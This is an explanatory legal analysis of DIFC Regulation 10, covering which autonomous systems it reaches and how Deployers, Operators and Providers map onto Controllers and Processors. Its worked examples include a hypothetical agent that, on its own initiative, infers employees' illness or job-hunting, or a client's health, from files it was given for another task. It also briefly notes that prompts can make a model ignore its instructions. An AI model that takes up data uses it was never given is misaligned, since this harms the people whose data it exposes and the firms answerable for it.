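# DIFC Regulation 10: which AI systems it covers, and who counts as deployer and operator

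## The data protection law behind Regulation 10

Regulation 10 is a rule on artificial intelligence and personal data in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has been in force since 1 September 2023 and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that handle information about people. It is part of DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) (the Regulations), which are made under the Data Protection Law, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the Law). Regulation 10 puts duties on a Deployer, roughly the business for which a system works, and on an Operator, roughly the supplier that runs the system for that business. It treats the Deployer as a Controller and the Operator as a Processor. Those last two terms come from the Law, so anyone applying Regulation 10 has to know how the Law defines them and whom it covers.

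### The DIFC and its Commissioner

The DIFC is a zone inside Dubai with its own civil and commercial law. According to *DIFC Annex A*, a document from the Global CBPR Forum, an international body concerned with cross-border privacy rules, the UAE's constitution and federal legislation allow the zone's authorities to regulate civil and commercial matters. The DIFC has codified many principles of English common law, and its courts may consult English judgments where the two bodies of law are consistent. The March 2022 consolidated text of the DIFC's *Data Protection Law* defines a "Third Country" as any jurisdiction other than the DIFC, "whether in the UAE or elsewhere". A bank in the zone that sends customer records to an office elsewhere in Dubai is therefore transferring them to a Third Country.

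The DIFC enacted its first data protection law in 2004, the year it was founded, and set up an independent commissioner's office in 2007, according to its *Commissioner of Data Protection* page. The Ruler of Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, enacted the current Law on 21 May 2020, and DIFC's *Data Protection Law Enactment Notice* (2020) set the Law to take effect on 1 July 2020.

The Commissioner of Data Protection, currently Jacques Visser, administers and enforces the Law and the Regulations. The Commissioner can investigate complaints, issue directions and impose fines. DIFC consultation papers also name Visser as Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority, the body whose board makes the Regulations. The Commissioner's office says in DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Law is largely based on the UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's General Data Protection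 Regulation. Where the Commissioner has published nothing on a topic, the office refers readers to guidance from the UK regulator. That guidance is of limited use for Regulation 10 because UK data protection law has no Deployer or Operator roles.

### Personal Data, Controllers and Processors

Schedule 1 of the Law defines the basic terms. Personal Data is any information referring to an identified or identifiable living person, who is known as the Data Subject. A person may be identifiable indirectly, through a location, an online identifier or some detail of their economic or social identity. Processing is any operation on Personal Data, automated or not, from collection and storage to consultation and erasure. The definition excludes what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, and what law enforcement authorities do to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

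A Controller is any person who "alone or jointly with others determines the purposes and means" of Processing. A Joint Controller makes those decisions together with another Controller. A Processor is any person who Processes Personal Data on behalf of a Controller, and a Sub-processor is one that a Processor appoints.

When a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the employees are Data Subjects, and their names, salaries and bank details are Personal Data. The company is the Controller because it decided why and how to use these records. The payroll firm is a Processor because it calculates the wages on the company's behalf. If the company and its parent decided together to compare salaries across the group, they would be Joint Controllers for that comparison. If the payroll firm used the salary records for its own market survey, it would be determining a purpose, and on the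 wording of Schedule 1 it would be a Controller for the survey.

As the last case shows, the roles attach to particular Processing, and one business can hold both. One can identify a Processor only after finding the Controller, the party that made the decisions, because a Processor always acts for a Controller.

### Whom the Law covers

The Regulations apply to any person to whom the Law applies, so Article 6 of the Law also sets the outer limit of Regulation 10. Part of that article applies the Law to all Processing by automated means and to manual Processing of records that belong to a structured filing system. Regulation 10 deals only with machine-based systems, so this part should rarely cause difficulty.

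Under Article 6(3), which covers the connection to the DIFC, the Law applies to a Controller or Processor incorporated in the DIFC, wherever the Processing takes place. If the Controller or Processor is incorporated elsewhere, the Law applies to its Processing in the DIFC under "stable arrangements", including transfers out of the DIFC. DIFC Amendment Law No. 1 of 2025 changed this provision. The amending law is dated 8 July 2025 and took effect on 15 July, according to *United Arab Emirates*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The table compares the March 2022 wording with the changes that law firms have reported.

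| Subject | March 2022 text | Since 15 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities incorporated in the DIFC, Article 6(3)(a) | Covered wherever they Process | No material change |
| Entities incorporated elsewhere, Article 6(3)(b) | Covered for Processing in the DIFC under stable arrangements, "other than on an occasional basis" | The words on occasional Processing are gone; the provision now names Sub-processors |
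| Meaning of "in the DIFC", Article 6(3)(c) | The means or personnel used are physically in the DIFC | Deleted |
| Offering goods or services to people in the DIFC, or monitoring them there | No such provision | Proposed but not adopted |

Dropping the words on occasional Processing from Article 6(3)(b) appears to be a substantive change, although the DIFC Authority presented its amendments as a clarification. In its February 2025 consultation paper, *DIFC Law Amendment Law No. 1 of 2025*, the Authority wrote that the changes matched the Commissioner's consistent reading of the provision. But the Commissioner's DIFC FAQs, which reproduce the older wording, describe a qualifying engagement as more than a one-off instance of Processing. Hadef & Partners, in *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*, conclude that the length and frequency of an arrangement no longer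 matter, and that a one-time contract may be enough. They rely on DIFC guidance under which a stable arrangement includes any legally binding or recognised agreement "of an existing, valid sort".

The deletion of Article 6(3)(c) is probably the more important change for AI, although the law firms do not discuss it in those terms. It removed a physical test, which looked at where the servers and staff were. For example, a London company might run an AI tool on servers in Ireland and have one client, a fund manager in the DIFC. Under the old test, the company had a decent argument that it Processed nothing in the zone, though the client's own computers might have weakened that argument.

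Baker McKenzie still consider the overall position unchanged in substance. DLA Piper, in *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025), leave open whether the deletion signals a broader reading of "in the DIFC" by the Commissioner. Hadef & Partners think the Law may well cover an outside vendor whose contract with a DIFC purchaser leads to the collection of Personal Data in the zone. They also cite a 2024 DIFC court decision about Careem, a ride-hailing company that used pick-up and drop-off points in the DIFC, as a sign of how far Article 6(3)(b) can reach. An overseas AI supplier with DIFC clients would be unwise to assume that keeping its servers outside the DIFC exempts it from the Law.

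The DIFC Authority had proposed to follow the GDPR and cover outside businesses that offer goods or services to people in the DIFC or monitor their behaviour there, but the enacted amendment leaves this out. A foreign chatbot company therefore does not come under the Law merely because it markets its product to people who work in the zone. There must also be Processing in the DIFC under a stable arrangement, though according to Hadef & Partners, a single contract could count as such an arrangement.

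Outside Article 6, the 2025 amendment gave Data Subjects a right to sue directly in the DIFC Courts. Controllers and Processors no longer have to check whether a public authority would respect Data Subjects' rights before giving it data, but they must still check that the request is valid and proportionate. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on these disclosures rose from $10,000 to $50,000. The maximum fine for starting high-risk Processing without an impact assessment rose from $20,000 to $50,000, which matters for AI because the Law's high-risk categories include some uses of new technology. The amendment also added a fine of up to $25,000 for Controllers that fail to submit a required annual assessment.

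The March 2022 consolidation of the Law, which contains the former Article 6(3), is still available on a UAE government website, so anyone checking the Law's scope needs a copy that includes the 2025 amendment.

### Which texts are binding

The Ruler makes the Law, and the board of the DIFC Authority makes the Regulations under it. Schedule 1 describes the Regulations as "binding in nature". A Controller or Processor that breaks them also contravenes the Law under Article 61, and the Commissioner can fine it. Guidance is "indicative and non-binding". According to Schedule 1, this category may include the Commissioner's guidance and the board's standards or codes of practice.

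The distinction matters for Regulation 10 because much of its explanation is in twelve footnotes that DIFC printed with the rule, each headed "Guidance". Schedule 1 does not mention such footnotes. But their heading suggests they belong to the non-binding category, and nothing in the Regulations gives them greater force, so it is fairly safe to infer that they are not binding.

Yet some of these guidance notes matter a lot. The explicit statement that purely automated systems, with no degree of autonomy, fall outside Regulation 10 appears only in a note. So does DIFC's comparison of an autonomous system to an employee of the Deployer, which it uses to explain why the Deployer should answer for what the system does. A note is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but the DIFC Courts could still read the binding text differently.

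The Commissioner's FAQs require even more caution because they sometimes simplify and, as the office warns, lack the force of law. For example, they define a Controller as a person "in the DIFC" who determines the purposes and manner of Processing. The definition in Schedule 1 has no territorial limit, so a reader relying on the FAQs might wrongly conclude that a foreign company can never be a Controller under the Law.

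### From the 2023 draft to the final rule

The DIFC Authority first proposed a more modest version of Regulation 10 in its consultation paper *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (April 2023), and invited comments until 17 May. The proposed title was "Personal Data Processed Through Digital Enablement Technology Systems", and the paper gave artificial intelligence as the example of such a system. The Authority argued that these systems used far more Personal Data than any earlier technology. It saw great potential in generative systems, which produce text, images, code and other material, but also a danger of bias and of harm to the people whose data they used.

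The Authority described AI systems as "still a vastly unknown quantity", but how to control the way businesses Process data was well known. It therefore proposed to start with the existing obligations of Controllers and Processors and to spell out what these required when AI was involved, such as clear notices to users and principles for designing algorithms. The Authority called this a "small but important first step" and expected guidance, with use cases and case studies, to provide a basis for further rules.

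The paper does not mention deployers or operators. Its six public consultation questions on Regulation 10 include an open one about what else the rules should address, but none directly about whether the Controller and Processor roles suit AI. Elsewhere in the paper, the Authority did ask about those roles, in a question about whether a landlord who finds documents left behind by a former tenant becomes a Controller or Processor of any Personal Data in them. Under the final Regulations, the finder is neither and instead has a separate status of "temporary custodian".

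For AI, the final text does the opposite and extends the old roles to people who might otherwise escape them. The version in force from 1 September 2023 refers to "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" and adds its own definitions of System, Deployer, Operator and Provider. (A Provider is, in short, a business that develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to others.) Gokulan reported at the time, in *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*, that Regulation 10 was the first enacted regulation of its kind in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

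In its guidance note to Regulation 10.1.1(b), DIFC explains that it created the new roles because some systems may have no person who is strictly "in control" of the Processing or "determining" its purposes. This problem does not arise in the payroll example, because the company chose the purpose before any Processing began. But suppose the company gives an AI agent its personnel records and tells it to reduce staff turnover. The agent then decides on its own to estimate which employees are ill or looking for other jobs. The company set a broad goal but never chose this use of the data, and neither did the developer. If nobody determined the purpose, there is no Controller under Schedule 1. There is no Processor either, since a Processor must act on behalf of a Controller, so the duties that the Law places on those two roles would apply to no one.

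How often this would happen is debatable. A company that lets an agent work on its personnel files has arguably determined the purposes and means broadly enough to be a Controller already. The note refers only to "potential problems" with the traditional concepts. Regulation 10 makes it unnecessary to settle the point, because it assigns a Controller's general responsibilities to whoever authorises the System or benefits from it. DIFC adapted the idea of a Deployer from the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and from the "user" in draft Chinese measures on generative AI.

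In June 2026 the DIFC opened a consultation on further changes to Regulation 10, with comments due by 18 July. The proposals would add safety to the list of design principles, develop the rules on the officer who oversees high-risk Systems, and let the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. They would not change how Regulation 10 divides responsibility between Deployers and Operators, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*.

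## Deciding whether a technology is a covered system

Regulation 10 places its duties on people who deal with a System, so a business must first decide whether its technology is one. DIFC defines the term in Regulation 10.1.1(a), which works as a test in four steps:

1. The technology is machine-based.
2. It operates in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner.
3. It can Process Personal Data, whether for purposes that people define, purposes that it defines itself, or both.
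4. It can generate output as a result of that Processing or on the basis of it.

A technology has to pass all four tests. The definition does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", although the regulator uses them freely. For example, DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) describes Regulation 10 as addressing the processing of personal data in AI systems. The heading of Regulation 10.3 also mentions AI, but headings do not affect meaning under the Law's rules of interpretation, which extend to the Regulations. A supplier therefore cannot take its product outside the definition by arguing that it is not really AI.

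### The OECD and EU models

In its guidance note to the definition, DIFC explains that it adapted the wording from the draft EU AI Act and the guidelines of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that adopted principles on AI in 2019. DIFC does not say which draft of the Act it used, but it was probably the European Parliament's version of June 2023. That version replaced "user", the European Commission's original term for a business that uses AI, with "deployer", the term DIFC borrowed.

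| Element | OECD, 2019 | EU Parliament draft, June 2023 | EU AI Act as adopted, 2024 | Regulation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels | Autonomous or semi-autonomous |
| Aims | Human-defined objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives | Human-defined purposes, self-defined purposes, or both |
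| Source of the output | Not specified | Not specified | The system infers from its input how to generate output | Processing of Personal Data |
| Output | Predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence an environment | Much the same | Much the same, plus content | Any output |

The DIFC definition is narrower than the others in one respect, since it covers only technology that can handle Personal Data. It is otherwise broad, because the system does not have to infer anything and its output does not have to influence anything. In the final EU text, inference is the main feature that separates AI from ordinary software. The DIFC definition relies on the words "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" alone to make that distinction.

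DIFC's most distinctive addition is the reference to purposes that a system defines for itself. The OECD's 2019 definition assumed that people set the objectives. DIFC also had to cover Processing whose purpose no person chose, and it created the Deployer role for the same reason.

### Machines, data and output

Few technologies will fail the machine-based step. Software and robots are machines, though a clerk who follows a written procedure is not. According to Hadef & Partners, the amendments proposed in June 2026 include guidance on how a System in a physical device should give users notice, for example through a voice-controlled assistant, which implies that a System can be part of such a device. The firm's summary lists no change to the definition of System.

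It can be hard to say where a System begins and ends. Suppose a bank's learned fraud detector passes a score to an ordinary payments program, which then blocks a payment. Regulation 10.2.2(a) refers to the "technology and processes comprising the System", which suggests that a System can have several parts. But the opening words of Regulation 10.2.2 refer to an application "employing Systems", which suggests that a System is one component of a larger product. The bank would be wise to assess the whole chain, from the customer's data to the blocked payment, because assessing only the detector would miss the effect on the customer.

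The word "can" means that a System only has to be capable of Processing Personal Data. A company that uses a general-purpose language model only to write code has a System, even if the model never receives a customer record, because it could Process one if an employee pasted it in. However, most of the duties in Regulation 10 apply only where Personal Data is actually Processed. The main exception is Regulation 10.3.1, which applies design principles such as fairness and security to Systems in products that "may impact a Data Subject".

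DIFC also expects Personal Data to be read broadly here. According to its note, the term could cover virtual personas that identify an individual, and Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) gives the example of personas created for the metaverse. The persona must still be traceable to a real person, so a name and a face alone do not make an invented game character a Data Subject.

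The Regulations do not define "output", and Regulation 1.1.3 gives uncapitalised expressions their natural meaning. A credit score, a paragraph of text and an instruction to another program should therefore all qualify.

### How much autonomy is enough

Regulation 1.1.3 also applies to "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", which the Regulations do not define. Their natural meaning doesn't help much, because people sometimes call a machine autonomous if it runs unattended, which would include a nightly backup.

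DIFC rejects that reading in its note. DIFC did not intend the definition to capture purely automated systems, because the Law already governs automated Processing. The note describes purely automated systems as having "no degree of autonomy in their operation" and says humans control them deterministically. AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), an unofficial plain-text copy in a collection of AI laws, omits the notes, so its readers will not see the exclusion.

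The exclusion is narrow, because a system with even slight autonomy does not fit it. But "deterministic" is an awkward word for the boundary. In computing, a program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and many trained machine-learning models meet this definition. A credit model, for example, may give the same applicant the same score every time. If that were enough for exclusion, much of the predictive AI that banks use would fall outside Regulation 10.

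The phrase about human control suggests a better reading, in which the test is whether people decided how the system gets from input to output. In a fixed-rule program, people write the rules that connect the two. In a learned model, people choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm works out the connection, and often nobody can state it as a rule. The model's output may be predictable even though nobody decided what it should be. Clyde & Co also read the definition as covering a broad range of systems that need minimal human input, including predictive as well as generative ones. In its April 2023 consultation paper, the DIFC Authority described systems that "learn how to Process Personal Data" from instructions and patterns, which also supports this reading.

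The final EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Its recitals describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and they exclude systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The Act came after Regulation 10 and does not bind the DIFC Courts, but it is a sensible guide to wording with the same origins.

Some technologies are still hard to classify. A script that picks employees at random for drug tests is not deterministic, so it does not match DIFC's description of a purely automated system. But few people would call it autonomous, and the binding definition requires autonomy, so the script should fall outside that definition. DIFC's separate guidance and FAQs on Regulation 10 are worth consulting for a borderline product.

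### What governs automation outside Regulation 10

A technology that fails the autonomy step is still subject to the Law. The most relevant provision is Article 38, on automated decisions. In the March 2022 text, it gives Data Subjects the right to object to a decision based solely on automated Processing, and to require a manual review, if the decision has legal or other seriously impactful consequences for them. Automated Processing includes Profiling, which means evaluating or predicting personal matters such as someone's health, finances or performance at work.

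The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the Data Subject, if applicable law authorises it, or if the Data Subject has given explicit consent. DIFC laws that require automated monitoring for fraud or money laundering count as authorisation. A Controller that relies on a contract or on consent must still allow manual review, and none of the exceptions applies to minors. The maximum fine for breaching Article 38 in that version of the Law is $100,000.

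Whether Article 38 applies depends on how a decision was made and how badly it affects someone, not on whether the technology was autonomous. A fixed formula that refuses loans without human involvement comes under Article 38 but not Regulation 10. A language model that drafts advice for a human adviser comes under Regulation 10, but probably not Article 38 as long as the adviser really makes the decision. A learned model that refuses loans by itself comes under both.

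### Purposes that people set and purposes that the System sets

The definition of System covers Processing for human-defined purposes, self-defined purposes, or both. Any purpose will normally be one or the other, so this wording excludes almost nothing. It prevents a supplier from arguing that Regulation 10 does not apply because the system defined the purpose itself.

According to DIFC's note to Regulation 10.2.2(b), human-defined purposes are ones that people set in advance and "hard code" into the System, which cannot change them. Self-defined purposes are ones that the System can generate itself. If a wealth manager tells a program to calculate each client's exposure to oil prices, the purpose is human-defined. The agent with the goal of reducing staff turnover arguably generated its own purpose when it decided to estimate which employees were ill.

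The definition puts no limit on self-defined purposes. The limit comes later, in Regulation 10.3.2(a), as a condition of commercial use. There, a System must be capable of Processing Personal Data only for purposes of these kinds:

- purposes that people have defined or approved;
- purposes that the System defines solely on the basis of human-defined principles and solely within human-defined constraints.

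Law firms have blurred this structure. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) defines a System as one that Processes data for human-defined purposes or for purposes it sets "within human‑set parameters". On that definition, an agent with no human-set parameters would not be a System, and the most dangerous technology would fall outside Regulation 10. Under the official text, such an agent is a System, and nobody may use it commercially to Process Personal Data. The same summary later states the condition correctly. Pinsent Masons' *DIFC sets out AI requirements in updated data protection regulations* overstates the restriction. It says AI systems may Process data only for human-defined or approved purposes, which omits the permission for self-defined purposes within limits.

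### "Hard coded" principles and learned models

In its notes, DIFC adds a condition that is not in the binding text. If a System can generate purposes, these must be based on an exhaustive set of detailed principles that humans have defined in advance and "hard coded" into the System, and that the System cannot change.

This suits conventional software. A programmer can write a line of code that stops a program from opening medical records, and the program will never open one unless the code contains a mistake. Developers can't write such a line for a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical values adjusted in training. They influence that behaviour with examples, feedback and written instructions, which make unwanted behaviour less likely but not impossible. A model can misinterpret an instruction, and a user may be able to write prompts that cause it to ignore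 one.

Developers can hard code limits in the software around the model, such as restricting which files an agent opens and which tools it uses, or requiring a person's approval before it sends anything. These limits work well for controlling data and actions but poorly for controlling purposes. An agent allowed to read a client's bank statements for tax planning could also use them to guess at the client's health, and file permissions can't block the second use while allowing the first.

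Taken literally, then, the notes would make it very hard to use a language-model agent commercially with Personal Data if the agent can set its own purposes. They would even cause problems for a plain chatbot, because an employee who types a request defines the purpose but has not hard coded it in advance.

There are good reasons to read the notes less literally. The binding text requires human-defined principles and constraints but does not mention code. DIFC puts "hard coded" in quotation marks each time, which suggests a loose use of the term. In its note to the deeming provision, DIFC also compares the Deployer's task to training employees and requiring them to follow privacy policies, which involves no hard coding. On this reading, people must set the limits and the System must be unable to rewrite them. A model with fixed instructions would have a reasonable case for meeting that requirement,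 while an agent that can edit its own instructions would not.

Some difficulty remains even on the softer reading. Regulation 10.3.2(a) is binding, and its test is what a System is capable of, so evidence that an agent has behaved well so far may not be enough. The safest approach is to rely on the word "human-approved". If the agent has to stop and ask a person before it uses data for any new purpose, and software outside the model enforces the stop, a person will have approved each new purpose. This works only if the agent recognises that a purpose is new.

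### Systems that resemble a living person

According to the first guidance note to Regulation 10, using a System that resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable living person is Processing of Personal Data about that person. DIFC reasons that the System itself consists of data, such as its program code. This applies even if the resemblance is accidental, and even if the System is not used to Process any Personal Data.

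DIFC wrote in its note that such use "will be" considered Processing. Mayer Brown reports that it "may" constitute Processing, which misstates the note but is probably closer to the law.

DIFC hardly needs the note to cover a deliberate copy of a person. A developer who builds a digital double from recordings of a person's face and voice stores and uses information that refers to that person. That information is Personal Data under the Law's definition, and running the double is an operation on it.

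Accidental resemblance is different. Suppose a company generates a synthetic voice from scratch and it happens to sound like a well-known Dubai broadcaster, though the company's files contain nothing taken from the broadcaster. The more natural view is that the voice resembles the broadcaster without being information about them, although one could argue that it refers to them because listeners make the connection. The reference to behaviour extends the idea further. A large language model can imitate the style of thousands of living writers, so on a literal reading, every use of the model might be Processing of Personal Data about all of them.

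The note is non-binding, and the DIFC Authority's board cannot use a footnote to its own Regulations to enlarge the definition of Processing, which is part of the Law. The Law also has no obvious gap for the note to fill. According to the Global CBPR Forum, English common law principles ultimately apply where a DIFC statute leaves a gap, but Schedule 1 already defines both Processing and Personal Data. Schedule 1 also excludes purely personal activity, so the note's phrase "for any purpose and in any manner" cannot bring in someone who makes an avatar of a friend for a private joke. These are inferences from the texts, and a court might give the note more effect.

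The note still matters in practice because the Commissioner will probably apply it before any dispute reaches court. A business found in breach has 30 days to appeal to the DIFC Courts under Article 63 of the Law, and it would have to make these arguments there. For a company launching a synthetic presenter in the DIFC, checking beforehand whether the presenter resembles a real person might cost less than an appeal.

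### Four technologies

| Technology | Machine-based | Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Can Process Personal Data | Can generate output from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule payments script | Yes | No, following DIFC's note | Yes | Yes | Not a System |
| Machine-learned credit score | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably a System |
| Language-model agent with client files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | System |
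| Avatar of a living executive | Yes | Only if it composes its own replies | Yes | Yes | Depends on the avatar |

A landlord's script collects rent on the first of each month and adds a $50 fee if a payment is five days late. It handles tenants' names and bank details without human involvement, but people wrote every rule, so it is purely automated and Regulation 10 does not cover it. The landlord must still comply with the rest of the Law. A late fee has legal consequences, so a tenant could object under Article 38 unless an exception applies, such as necessity under the lease. Regulation 10 would cover the script if the landlord added a learned model that predicts which tenants will default and adjusts their fees.

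A bank that trains a credit-scoring model on past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default should treat the model as a System, because an algorithm set its weights and "semi-autonomous" is easy to satisfy. The bank's best argument against coverage is that it has frozen the model, checked it and chosen the cut-off score itself. This argument is strongest for a simple formula with a dozen weights that a credit officer can read, but the bank should treat even that formula as a System if an algorithm set the weights. A points table that the credit officers wrote themselves would not be a System. The learned model should easily meet the purpose condition in Regulation 10.3.2(a), because the bank has fixed its one purpose and the model cannot change it.

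**The agent.** A wealth manager gives a language-model agent access to client files and asks it to prepare advisers for meetings. The agent decides which files to open, what to look for and what to write. Of the four examples, this is the most clearly a covered system. Even a much simpler chatbot would probably qualify, since Khaleej Times names ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney as prominent examples. It is harder to decide whether the firm may use the agent commercially, because a broad instruction to "prepare the adviser" allows for many self-defined purposes, such as inferring a client's state of health from pharmacy payments. The firm would need to write down which uses are acceptable, block what it can in software, and require approval for the rest.

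A company creates a video avatar of its chief executive to speak to investors. If the avatar only plays recorded clips, it has no autonomy and is not a System, though the clips are Personal Data. If a language model composes its answers, the avatar passes all four steps, since it can Process investors' questions as well as the executive's face and voice. The likeness note adds nothing here because the company copied the executive on purpose. It would matter if the company had ordered an anonymous presenter and received one that looked like a rival's chief executive.

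## Identifying the deployer, the operator and the provider

Once a business knows that its technology is a System, it can work out whether each party is a Deployer, Operator or Provider, the three roles defined in Regulation 10.1.1. One company can hold several roles at once. The definitions depend on what each party does and what it gains, so the labels in a contract don't determine which roles a party holds.

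### Deployers

Under Regulation 10.1.1(b), a person is the Deployer of a System if any one of these is true:

- the System operates under the person's authority;
- it operates on the person's direction;
- it operates for the person's benefit;
- the person receives the benefit of its operation or of any output it generates.

Under the official test, a Deployer is someone who has authority over a System, directs it or benefits from it. Any one of these is enough, so a holding company that directs the AI recruitment agent its subsidiary uses is a Deployer even if only the subsidiary benefits. Khaleej Times describes the test more narrowly, as requiring both authority and benefit.

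Under the definition, a person can be a Deployer without running, supervising or hosting the System, and without determining any purpose of the Processing. A bank therefore cannot avoid the role by pointing out that an agent runs on a vendor's servers, or that the agent inferred customers' health without being instructed to.

Individuals can also be Deployers. When an employee types instructions into a company chatbot, the sensible reading is that the employee does so on the company's behalf, which makes the company the Deployer. The definition does not make this explicit, however, and "direction" read literally would cover the employee.

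### Providers and Operators

A Provider develops a System, or has one developed for it, with a view to making it available to Operators or Deployers. A bank that builds a credit model only for its own use is therefore a Deployer but not a Provider. If the bank later licenses the model to other lenders, its status is less clear, because "with a view to" seems to refer to its aim during development. The bank would become a Provider if it developed a new version for those lenders.

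An Operator must meet all of these conditions under Regulation 10.1.1(c):

- it is a Provider;
- it operates or supervises the System;
- it does so on behalf of a Deployer, or otherwise for the Deployer's benefit;
- it acts on the Deployer's direction.

It does not need to have any control over how the System Processes Personal Data.

An Operator must also be a Provider, which excludes some companies that run AI systems for others. Suppose a bank builds its own assistant and hires a hosting company to run it. The host neither developed nor commissioned the assistant, so it is not a Provider and cannot be an Operator. It still Processes client records on the bank's behalf, which should make it an ordinary Processor under the Law. DIFC may not have intended this exclusion, since its guidance note describes an Operator as a "technical service provider" acting on the Deployer's instructions,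 and the host fits that description. But the note cannot override the definition. If the host adds its own software or instructions to the assistant, it may then have developed a System, in which case it could be a Provider.

A vendor that runs an AI system online for its client is an Operator, but one that delivers the software and leaves the client to run it is only a Provider. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, says that a third-party vendor supplying an AI system would be the operator and the firm acquiring it the deployer. This is right only for the first kind of vendor.

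The Regulations do not define "supervises", which complicates that distinction. A vendor that monitors a model remotely and corrects its behaviour could well be supervising it, even if the client owns the servers. Whether the vendor is an Operator may therefore depend on the maintenance contract.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually runs it independently, not at the direction of a Deployer. It would then be a Provider and, because the chatbot operates under its authority, also a Deployer. A DIFC firm whose staff use the chatbot for work would be another Deployer.

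For anyone reusing EU compliance documents, "operator" has a different meaning in the EU AI Act, where it is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others.

### Treating Deployers as Controllers

Regulation 10.3.4, the deeming provision, treats a Deployer as a Controller and an Operator as a Processor for the purposes of both Regulation 10 and the Law. Unlike an ordinary Controller, a Deployer might have determined neither the purposes nor the means of Processing.

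The ordinary definitions and the deeming provision often give the same answer. A bank that decides to score loan applicants and chooses a model for it is a Controller under both. The deeming provision matters when the System chose the purpose itself, or when a party benefits from Processing that somebody else arranged. It covers only Processing by the System, so if a loan officer copies a score into an email, responsibility for the email depends on the ordinary definitions.

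An Operator that acts as a Processor is still responsible for its own decisions. Under Article 24(9) of DIFC's *Data Protection Law*, a Processor that infringes the Law by determining purposes and means becomes a Controller for that Processing. For example, a vendor that uses a client's transcripts to train a product for other customers becomes a Controller for that training.

Regulation 10 has no deeming provision for Providers. A Provider that sells software and never handles the client's data is neither a Controller nor a Processor of that data. But a Provider that trains its model on client records for its own purposes is a Controller under the ordinary definition. DIFC appears to accept this, since its 2024 award entry refers to a "Deployer, Operator or Provider in its capacity as a Controller".

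A System may also have more than one Deployer, in which case the deeming provision allows for Joint Controllers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Changes are necessary because Joint Controllers normally determine purposes and means together, and Deployers might not have determined any. Regulation 10 does not explain when Deployers are joint, but the clearest case is two banks that commission an agent to screen one shared list of clients. They would need a written agreement dividing their responsibilities, and would have to make it or a summary available to affected clients. Under Article 23, each bank would still be responsible to Data Subjects for all of a Controller's obligations.

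Online services raise a harder problem because hundreds of firms may use the same assistant. On a literal reading, each firm is a Controller for all of the Processing by "that System", including the Processing of other firms' client records. DIFC can't have intended that, and a court would probably hold each firm responsible only for the Processing that the assistant carries out for that firm.

### A System as an employee

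In its guidance note, DIFC justifies the deeming provision by comparing a System to an employee. It reasons that a System working under the Deployer's authority and for the Deployer's benefit is in a "substantially similar" position to an employee, so the Deployer should be liable for the System's actions as it would be for an employee's.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee works well when a company uses its own agent. If a personnel officer, told to reduce staff turnover, started guessing which colleagues were ill, the company could hardly defend itself by saying it never asked for the guesses. It gave the officer the task and the files and stood to gain from the result, just as it does with an agent.

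But employers have a defence that Deployers lack. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket chain was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a personal grudge. The deeming provision covers everything the System does with Personal Data, with no such exception. This stricter rule is reasonable because an AI agent cannot act in a private capacity. When it does something wrong, the cause is usually its design, its instructions or someone's interference with it.

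The comparison to an employee is weaker when a vendor runs the System. Because the vendor trains the System, updates it and can withdraw it, the System looks more like an agency worker than an employee of the Deployer. The comparison does not hold at all for someone who only receives output, since reading a consultant's report does not make the reader the employer of the consultant's staff.

DIFC's notes differ on whether a Deployer's responsibility depends on both authority and benefit or on either one. In the employee note, DIFC says the Deployer should be accountable because it benefits from the System and the System operates under its authority. In the note to the definition, DIFC assigns responsibility to whoever "authorizes or benefits". The binding definition matches the second, much broader version.

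### How far "benefit" reaches

Suppose a DIFC investment fund pays a consultancy for a report on the executives of a company it may buy, and the consultancy uses a language-model agent to write it. The fund might not know that the consultancy used AI. But it receives the benefit of the agent's output, so on a literal reading it is a Deployer, and the law treats it as a Controller for the agent's Processing. Under the ordinary definition of Controller, it would be one only for what it does with its own copy of the report.

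Good textual arguments support this result. The definition already covers a person for whose benefit the System operates, so the separate reference to receiving the benefit of any output should have some additional meaning. Regulation 10.3.2 also prohibits people from receiving the benefit or output of a System in commercial use that fails its conditions, which suggests that the drafters had recipients in mind.

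"Benefit" must have some limit. If a vendor's fees for running a System were enough, every paid Operator would also be a Deployer. The law would then treat the Operator as a Controller for the same Processing, and the separate role of Operator would serve little purpose. A corporate borrower also benefits when a System approves its loan, but it would be strange to call the borrower a Deployer.

One workable limit, which is not in the text, would count a person as a Deployer only if they arranged to receive a System's output, not if they merely came across it. On that test, the fund would be a Deployer if it knew or expected that an agent would write the report. A cautious fund should still ask the consultancy whether it uses an agent, because the Commissioner could apply the literal wording.

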